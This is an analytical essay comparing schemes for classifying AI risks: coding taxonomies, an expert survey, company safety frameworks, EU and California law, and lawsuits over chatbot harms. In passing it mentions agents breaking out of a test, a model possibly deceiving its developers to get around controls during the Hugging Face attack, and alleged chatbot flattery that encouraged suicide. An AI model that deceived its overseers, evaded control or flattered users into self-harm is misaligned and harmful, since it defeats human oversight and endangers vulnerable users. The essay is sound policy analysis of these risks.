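The largest cell (18%) contains intentional harm that people do with deployed systems, which is close to misuse. The next largest (14%) contains unexpected harm from deployed AI systems, and includes both a chatbot's factual errors and agents that break out of a test.

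"Other" accounts for 20% of the risks by entity, 30% by intent and 25% by timing. Only about half of the coded risks have a definite answer for all three factors. That is around two fifths of all 1,725 risks, including those that Slattery and colleagues could not code.

The label "other" covers different situations. Models use a lot of electricity both before and after deployment, so the timing of this harm is labelled "other" even though it is known. A warning that external tools raise privacy problems is also labelled "other" for intent, because it leaves unclear whether the harm is intended. Separate labels for "both" and "unclear" would preserve this difference.

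A known side effect counts as intentional here, because it is an expected result of pursuing a goal. In the third year of the chatbot story, the team would therefore get the same label as people who use AI to poison a water supply, whereas Critch and Russell put the two in different types.

The shares measure how often documents describe a kind of risk, not how likely or severe it is, so a worry that appears in 40 documents can count 40 times. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this, but they suggest that regulators could address risks from human decisions through training requirements and risks from AI systems through technical standards. Nearly half of the human risks are coded as intentional harm after deployment, and training requirements would not have stopped GTG-1002.

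#### Whether two people would choose the same code

Three researchers divided the risks among themselves, and each discussed their coding with the team where necessary. Because no two researchers independently coded the same risk, their rate of agreement cannot be calculated.

Slattery and colleagues did measure agreement when choosing documents. Two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 articles (91%), and later on every full text they both checked. But it is much easier to judge whether an article proposes a taxonomy of AI risks than whether a risk is intentional. Slattery and colleagues accept that they have not shown that outsiders could use the scheme reliably, and recommend testing it.

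Such a test would have to account for agreement by chance. Two coders who assigned timing at random, in the same proportions as the repository (13%, 62% and 25%), would agree about 46% of the time (0.13² + 0.62² + 0.25² ≈ 0.46). Real coders who agreed on 60% of the risks would be only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

### Seven labels for one risk

In Chin's scheme, a risk's profile consists of labels for intent, competence, entity, number of agents, linearity, reach and order. Linearity describes whether the chain of events is simple or involves feedback and cascades. Reach describes whether the consequences stay with those involved in an activity or fall on outsiders. Order separates direct effects from reactions to them, such as political instability after AI has put many people out of work.

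Chin suggests measures for each label, such as mapping the interactions where several agents interact. For non-linear risks, the measures include methods that analyse a whole system for unsafe interactions, because the system may fail even when each part works properly.

The dimensions allow 192 profiles, and Chin works out six of them. The profile for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks differs from the one for cyberattacks only in the entity. Chin lists the entity as human for the former but "variable" for cyberattacks, since AI agents could in theory carry them out without people. Nine of the 42 entries in the summary of the six profiles are "variable", so this method has a leftover category too.

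These labels have no numerical values, so we can't add them up to learn which risk is worse. They are also easy to dispute. Chin classes the reach of a biological attack as internal, although most victims of a pandemic would have no connection to the activity that caused it. Chin's detailed description of gradual loss of control leaves competence and order variable, but the summary lists the risk as competent and first-order. If one author can give the same risk two profiles, different coders will probably disagree as well.

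### One shortage under three methods

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that orders supplies for hospitals, and 3,000 hospitals each run a copy. A factory fire delays a shipment of anaesthetic. Every copy orders a little extra, so wholesalers' stocks fall, and every copy then orders more because stocks are falling. Within a week, some hospitals have enough for six months and others have none, and surgeons across the country are cancelling operations.

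The company had seen a smaller rush on surgical gloves the year before, and its engineers expected the same to happen with a drug sooner or later. But hospitals liked that the agent rarely let them run out, so the company did not change it.

| Method | Classification | What could change it | Where it directs attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Type 4: wilful indifference | Type 3 if the engineers had thought the glove rush was a one-off | The company, through audits and regulation |
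| MIT causal scheme | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Human and intentional if the coder focuses on the decision to leave the agent alone | Technical standards for the agent |
| Chin's dimensions | Unintentional, competent, AI, multi-agent, non-linear, external reach, first-order | Second-order if the coder treats the cancelled operations as a reaction to the shortage | Interactions between the copies |

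In the three-part division, the shortage would be an unintended social effect, because nobody wanted it and any hospital could have cancelled its order. But the category fits imperfectly, since the "society" that reacted badly consisted largely of copies of one program.

The decision tree gives the clearest answer about blame, but its label would be the same if a single faulty agent had bought up the whole supply. The profile records the feedback between the copies but has no category for the glove rush. An investigator could reasonably use both, because the hospitals need someone to change how the copies interact and someone to make the company carry out that change.

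### What 272 experts ranked

None of these methods shows which risks deserve attention first. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put that question to 272 experts from 37 countries in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

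The study used the MIT repository's other scheme, which sorts risks by kind of harm, with 24 kinds in all, rather than by cause. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how severe they expected the harm to be over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion.

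In a separate question, all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. The table lists the five most severe risks if nobody adds new safeguards, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Mean severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe | Chosen as a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | Not among the five most chosen |
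| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Not among the five most chosen |

Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, so it is safer to treat the five as tied. The rankings also differed between the two questions, with overreliance on AI eighth among the experts' concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have worried about risks outside their own field, or about harms that the severity scale did not fully capture.

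The percentages are the experts' beliefs, and they are probably somewhat too high. Some of the experts volunteered, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasts. The threshold is also uneven, because a $100 billion loss is far more common than an event that kills a million people. The experts thought practical, affordable safeguards would lower the chance of catastrophe to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 7% for competitive dynamics, but each expert had to imagine what those safeguards would be.

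#### How the categories affect the ranking

Saeri and colleagues recognise that their categories overlap and hide distinctions. They did not repeat the survey with different categories, but their figures show how much the ranking could change.

An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under dangerous capabilities or under weapons and cyberattacks. If the experts had exactly the same disasters in mind for both categories, the chance of catastrophe in a merged category would be about 21%. If they had entirely separate disasters in mind, and no two could happen in the same five years, it would be about 42%.

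Splitting a category has the opposite effect. The "weapons and cyberattacks" category includes both national programmes for autonomous weapons and lone criminals with ordinary AI tools. If these were separate categories and each accounted for half of the 21%, both would have a lower chance of catastrophe than false information, although the total danger would be the same.

The same applies to the question about the experts' concerns, in which 22.1% chose disinformation and influence and 21.6% chose the loss of a shared sense of reality. Unless about 17% or more of the experts chose both, a single category combining them would have ranked above weapons and cyberattacks.

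Some of the categories also differ in kind. Competition between developers, for example, is mainly a cause of other risks on the list, so an expert who rates both competition and the attacks it leads to will count some of the same disasters twice.

We can't tell from the ranking whether misuse is worse than loss of control, because the "dangerous capabilities" category covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and accidents. We can be fairly confident that the experts were worried about very capable systems and about weapons, but the exact order depends too much on the choice of categories to guide a budget.

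### When most cases end up under "other"

The scale in Saeri and colleagues' study was careful but had gaps. Its severe level ended at losses of $10 billion and its catastrophic level began at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fell into neither. The scale also had no place for harm to AI systems themselves, although AI welfare was one of the 24 risks. The experts found AI welfare hard to rate, and Saeri and colleagues warn against treating its low score as a judgement that it is unimportant.

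Examining the risks that don't fit a coding scheme can show which categories it lacks. Slattery and colleagues based their list of harms on *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger and colleagues, 2022), which had six categories. When they sorted their collection, the risks that most often failed to fit included unsafe or unreliable AI systems, security weaknesses and competition between developers. They added a seventh category for the safety and failures of AI systems, and more than three quarters of the documents turned out to discuss it. Leaving those risks under "other" would have hidden one of the field's main concerns.

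In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, July 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist affiliated with Harvard and OpenAI, sorts the ways that AGI could turn out very badly. His categories are catastrophic misuse, misalignment and loss of control, concentration of power among a few people, and a shift of world power towards authoritarian countries. He puts everything else in a category he calls a "hot mess", in which many factors combine to cause a very bad outcome and nobody can point to a single cause. If AGI does turn out badly, he guesses that it will happen this way.

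It is only a guess, but a plausible one for the reasons Bales and Kasirzadeh give for expecting harms to combine. However, the size of this category depends partly on how strictly the others are defined. Barak describes a hot mess as both "none of the above" and "all of the above", and the same disaster can count as either.

Suppose cyberattacks close a country's hospitals, its president uses AI to spy on the opposition, and a hostile neighbour gains military superiority. The country could have coped with any two of these, but not all three. The case fits three of Barak's named categories if an analyst counts every cause whose removal would have prevented the disaster, but none if she counts only causes that would have been sufficient by themselves. Under the second rule, most complicated disasters would be classed as hot messes, whatever AI was like.

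The analyst can avoid the problem by recording all three causes and noting that none was sufficient alone. This detail matters because Barak separates the scenarios partly to show that a remedy for one can make another worse. Restricting powerful models to trusted users might have prevented the cyberattacks, but it could also have helped the president by keeping those models from the journalists and courts that were supposed to watch him. A minister told only that the disaster was a "hot mess" wouldn't know whether access was too wide or too narrow.

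## What changes when a harm is put in a different category

Most remedies for harm from AI need an AI company to carry them out, and each company has its own list of dangers that can delay a product. A company can delay a model for weeks over a danger on its list, but may give other dangers no more than a paragraph in a report.

### Dangers that can stop a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability, which it calls tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of them, OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, the model needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further work until it has specified them.

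Keeping these promises can take considerable resources. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. The April 2025 framework appears to be the latest that OpenAI has published, but the article's title indicates that a new one is on the way.

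OpenAI's framework lists separate safeguards against severe harm from malicious users and from misaligned models, which correspond closely to misuse and loss of control. Against a malicious user, OpenAI can train the model to refuse, watch for abuse, or give access only to people it trusts. Against a misaligned model, it can try to show that the model follows instructions, that overseers would catch misbehavior, or that the model has no means of doing the damage. The framework has no similar list for harm that arises when millions of people use a well-behaved model as intended.

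A danger has to meet five criteria before OpenAI makes it a tracked category. The table applies them to one danger that OpenAI tracks and two that it doesn't, flattery and gradual loss of influence. OpenAI has not published its own assessment of those two, so the answers are judgements about how the criteria would apply. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

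| Criterion | Help with a biological weapon | Flattery by chatbots | Gradual loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible route to severe harm | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Measurable with tests of the model | Largely | Flattery is, but its effect on society is not | No |
| Severe | Yes | Only if small harms add up across many users | Yes |
| Impossible with the tools of 2021 | Yes, for a novice | Flattery is old, but the scale is new | Yes |
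| Felt at once, or impossible to remedy | Yes | Usually neither | Slow, but perhaps impossible to remedy |

The last criterion excludes slow harm unless nobody could undo it, so a gradual loss of influence might meet that criterion. Such a loss fails the criteria as a whole mainly because no test of a single model could detect it.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have comparable policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, focuses on catastrophic dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and misalignment, but it treats persuasion differently from OpenAI's policy.

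### Why two companies classified persuasion differently

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion. A model reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In April 2025, OpenAI removed the category. It said that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm. OpenAI said it would instead rely on its published rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

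In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this unconvincing. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denied that this excuses the company. Fortune (2025) reported that other critics objected to the removal, although some safety experts praised the new framework for its clearer categories.

The criticism is strongest for the extreme case that OpenAI used to track. A model that could persuade almost anyone to do almost anything could persuade a laboratory technician to release a pathogen, so it would pose a risk of severe harm by OpenAI's own definition. OpenAI's argument works better for weaker persuasion, such as a chatbot that shifts opinions on a proposed road bypass by a few points. OpenAI could have kept the extreme threshold and handled everything below it elsewhere.

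In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own framework. The new threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Google said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people.

OpenAI and Google were considering much the same ability. OpenAI saw it as a problem that society would have to help solve, and stopped treating it as a reason to delay a model. Google put it under misuse because a malicious user could exploit it, and gave it a threshold. A threshold written for misuse covers the landowner who pays for a chatbot to argue against a road, but it does not clearly cover the retired teacher whose chatbot flattered her into the same opinion.

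OpenAI brought manipulation back into its documents in May 2026, when it published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. The framework covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger for each risk except manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

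That is a reasonable view of propaganda campaigns, which a company can often recognise only when they are under way. But monitoring cannot stop a release, so the law brought the category back without the power to block releases that makes a tracked category effective. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new policy, it said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and that framework still does not include persuasion.

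OpenAI's rules for how its models behave address some of the same issues. In October 2026, the company reorganised them around five values, including human agency, which means that models should help people make their own decisions. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new rules. OpenAI already sells models that fall short of these values, although it can't sell a model at the High level for biology without safeguards.

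### What the law requires companies to assess

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk very broadly, including foreseeable negative effects on public health, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole" if they can spread at scale. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) used this definition to review 86 papers and found 13 categories of systemic risk. These include damage to democracy, the concentration of power, and lasting and possibly irreversible changes to social structures and relationships. They did not judge how plausible any of the risks were.

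The EU's code of practice narrows this down to the four risks that OpenAI copied into its own policy. Every company that signs the code must include these four on its list. It must also look for other systemic risks that its models may pose, and could add loneliness or dependence depending on what it finds.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it to show compliance must do so by other means.

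Both of the relevant definitions in the code fit slow social effects poorly. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The port's staff can do all three with their AI system. Stix and colleagues point out that the code covers losses of control that people could later reverse, which makes its definition wider than the International AI Safety Report's in that respect. But the definition concerns people's power over a model, and the port's problem is that it can't manage without its AI system.

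OpenAI's version defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives election interference as one example. The code's own wording also covers beliefs, and refers to the targeting of large populations or important decision-makers. "Strategic" and "targeting" both suggest that someone has a plan. If a chatbot learned to flatter from users' clicks, nobody planned the flattery, so its maker could argue that the definition doesn't apply. A regulator might reply that the company chose the reward. Neither argument has been tested in a published decision.

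#### California's thresholds

Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

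The thresholds are much lower than those in OpenAI's voluntary framework, which start at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. They are also easier to apply than "society as a whole". But the words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up. Suppose a fault in a chatbot with 1.2 billion users led to one extra suicide a year for every million users. That would be 1,200 deaths a year, 24 times the threshold, but each would be a separate incident. Uuk and colleagues found that systemic risks tend to be cumulative, so the wording excludes much of what they describe.

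The list of what the model must do excludes other cases. Suppose the hospitals' ordering agents in the anaesthetic shortage example caused 60 deaths in a week. A lawyer might persuade a court that the deaths were one incident, but the agents placed orders as the hospitals had asked, and did not help with a weapon, commit a crime or evade anyone's control.

The law also lists loss of control among the safety incidents that developers must report, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody physically, so it would not count on that ground. It might count as a case of a model deceiving its developers to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

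A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would define loss of control far more broadly. The definition, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". The Hugging Face attack would qualify, but so would many trivial faults, and officials who received a report of every one might easily miss the next serious attack.

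### When a harmful conversation becomes a defective product

Adam Raine died by suicide at 16. In 2025 his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had endorsed his most self-destructive thoughts and encouraged him to end his life. Many people would call a teenager's growing reliance on a chatbot a social effect if it were common among teenagers, but the Raines' lawyers describe it as a fault in a product.

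The Raines' lawsuit over ChatGPT relies partly on strict liability, under which a careful maker can still owe compensation for a defective product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines argue ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Families in similar suits also allege negligence and a failure to warn. They point to design choices including a memory that stored intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, flattery and constant availability.

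Treating a death linked to a chatbot as a case of defective design changes what the plaintiffs must prove. They have to show that the design contributed to that death, rather than that chatbots harm people on average, which is difficult to show even with thousands of participants. Their best evidence may be the conversation itself. But proving a cause in one case is hard too, because a person in despair may have had many reasons for it. Some of the alleged defects are also debatable, such as constant availability, which nobody considers a fault in a crisis line.

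#### What OpenAI means by "misuse"

OpenAI denies the Raines' claims. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company as saying that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT".

In a product case, unlike in risk taxonomies, "misuse" means using something in a way the maker did not intend, such as standing on a swivel chair to change a light bulb. Makers in California are generally still responsible for misuse they could reasonably have foreseen, so the argument depends heavily on whether OpenAI could have expected a distressed teenager to confide in its chatbot. Someone who read only the word "misuse" might wrongly put Adam in the same category as the voice-cloning fraudster.

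On 3 February 2026, a judge in San Francisco agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines'. The order, in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also paused the suits until a trial judge was assigned to the group. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. Mondaq noted that the court had not decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death. In October, lawyers filed four more suits that they expected to join the group.

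The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists four suits against OpenAI that also rely on a Californian law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. A claim under that law depends mainly on intention, which is irrelevant to strict liability. A family can plead both and see which one the evidence supports, but a taxonomy that gives each harm one label doesn't allow this.

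#### Whether a chatbot is a product at all

An earlier case shows how the line between technology and society can decide a lawsuit. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the judge treating the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it, rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". According to Mondaq, the ruling left open whether the app is a product. Both readings can be right if the judge decided only that the claims could proceed. The case settled before she had to decide more.

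Flattery by an AI system is hard to classify as either design or expression. The National Law Review notes that the plaintiffs in San Francisco complain of a "sycophantic design", and training does produce the tendency to flatter. But users encounter flattery only as words, and the harm depends on what those words express. A court that treats flattery as expression might protect it, while one that treats it as design might order the company to change it.

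Other suits against OpenAI cover almost every category, as the table shows. All of the allegations are unproven.

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | Place in the three-part division |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | ChatGPT encouraged a teenager's suicide | None for one death; unintended social effect if the pattern is widespread |
| Bowen Wan | ChatGPT planned how a woman with epilepsy could stop taking her medicine, and she died | None |
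| Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT failed to recognise a threat and helped a gunman | Misuse by the gunman |
| Iowa's count on autonomous agents | OpenAI tested agents in an unlawful way | Loss of control, on the broad definition |

Wan's case closely resembles that of the patient with the wrong dose, who fits none of the three categories. This isn't a problem in court, because product law covers defective products whatever caused the defect. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI's rules firmly prohibit models from reproducing copyrighted text, while its guidance on medical advice carries less authority. Her parents' lawyers say this proves that OpenAI knew how to build the protection Wan needed. OpenAI has called the case heartbreaking and said that she used a model it has since discontinued.

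In the Florida shooting case, OpenAI said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Musk said something similar about Grok, that the user who broke the law should answer for it. This defence is stronger when the user hurt someone else than when the user was the victim, because a criminal's decision comes between the product and the harm.

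### Who has to act, and who has to prove it

The company policies, laws and lawsuits give each category a different person to act, a different remedy and a different kind of evidence.

| Category | Who usually has to act | Usual remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Developers and the police | Refusals, monitoring, limits on access, prosecution | What a model can do and what a user asked for |
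| Loss of control | Developers | Containment, oversight, a pause in development | Tests of ability and records of what a system did |
| Harmful advice to one person | Developers, often after a lawsuit | Compensation or a change of design | The conversation, the injury and a link between them |
| Unintended social effect | Lawmakers and regulators, with developers in a smaller part | Warnings, age limits, disclosure, public spending | Studies of many people over months or years |

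The category matters most when the evidence is uncertain. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Doubt therefore leads to more caution about weapons and cyberattacks, but for manipulation, where OpenAI says its methods are immature, it leads to more research while the product stays on sale.

Moving a harm between categories can reverse the burden of proof. Suppose a company finds weak evidence that its new model makes users dependent on it. If dependence had a threshold like the one for cyberattacks, the company would have to add safeguards or show that the danger was small. Without a threshold, its critics must show that the danger is large, which may take a year of data that only the company holds.

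### Whether social effects fall between institutions

Several governments have acted directly on unintended social effects, even though companies leave these effects to society and laws on catastrophe set their threshold at 50 casualties.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to intervene if users showed signs of addiction. It also prohibited companies from designing a service to replace people's social lives, and required a human to take over when a user talked of suicide. These duties address dependence and apply whether or not a company intended harm.

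A second California law, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and every three hours they must remind users they know to be children to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed suits against OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, their main accusation is that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The attorneys general cite harms such as dangerous medical advice and help with violence, describe flattery as a way of making users dependent, and raise concerns about rogue agents. Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A state that sues over a misleading promise doesn't need to decide which category each harm belongs to.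 However, a company could escape this charge by promising less, without making its product any safer.

Companies do not neglect social harms as a category either. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies to see which AI risks they acknowledged. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment. We would expect the opposite if social effects were the neglected category. Discrimination probably gets more attention because it has been illegal in many countries for decades, so companies already had lawyers working on it.

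The sample behind those figures left out several leading developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange, and a company may manage a risk without mentioning it in public. Even so, the study gives some support to a narrower version of the claim. Almost no company acknowledged the concentration of power or the race between developers, although the experts Saeri and colleagues had surveyed put both among the most severe risks.

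The social effects that institutions have taken up each involve a recognisable product and usually a recognisable victim, such as a child who talked to a chatbot for six hours. A regulator can order a reminder for that child, but it has no comparable order for a graduate whom nobody hired, or for citizens whose government gradually needs them less. Small harms can also go unaddressed even when the product is clear, because no lawyer will take the case of a man whose brother never apologised, though there may be a million like him.

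The claim is too broad as people usually put it, but it holds for effects spread across a whole society and for harms too small to sue over. Lawmakers could still deal with those through taxes, labour law or schools. But none of the bodies in charge of these areas has a duty to watch for the effects, whereas OpenAI has to test for cyberattacks before every major release.

### The case for a narrow scope

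Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety includes structural risks among its four categories but sets them aside for two reasons. They are a large collection of different problems, each of which may need its own approach, and they are harder for a developer to address because they often call for new norms or institutions. The paper also leaves out mistakes, on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering can handle them and they are less likely to cause severe harm.

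These are good reasons for a technical research programme. An engineer can make a model refuse to design a virus, but can't restructure the labour market. If a company claimed responsibility for how society adapts to AI, people might reasonably object that nobody had elected it.

A narrow list also makes thresholds possible. OpenAI can test whether a model finds serious security flaws without help, and outsiders can repeat the test. If it had instead promised to delay any model that might weaken society, managers who wanted to launch and critics who objected could always find economists to support them, so the promise would not settle which models to delay.

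Money and attention are also limited. If monitoring one dangerous ability takes 20% more computing, a company can't do the same for all 13 categories that Uuk and colleagues found. Biology experts can't help much with loneliness, and a safety team that has to write about every harm may have less time to examine a model that could break into a hospital's computers.

These arguments justify a short list of dangers that stop a release, but they are a much weaker case for measuring only those dangers. Flattery is a social problem that a company can measure cheaply and numerically before launch. After its own failure with flattery in 2025, OpenAI decided that problems with a model's personality could block a release, so a company can have such a check without adding loneliness to a framework for preventing mass casualties.

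Effects that nobody can test in advance could be subject to a reporting rule instead of a threshold. Saeri and colleagues propose that companies report on a standard set of AI risks, plus others that depend on their industry and role. They cite evidence from climate policy that when Britain made listed companies publish their emissions, publication alone led to a modest cut of about 8% compared with similar firms elsewhere in Europe.

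Dependence is harder to report than carbon because it has no agreed unit. Somebody would first have to decide whether to count hours of use, failed attempts to stop, or friends seen less often. Companies would probably choose a measure that flattered them, so a regulator should set it, using data that the companies would have to share.
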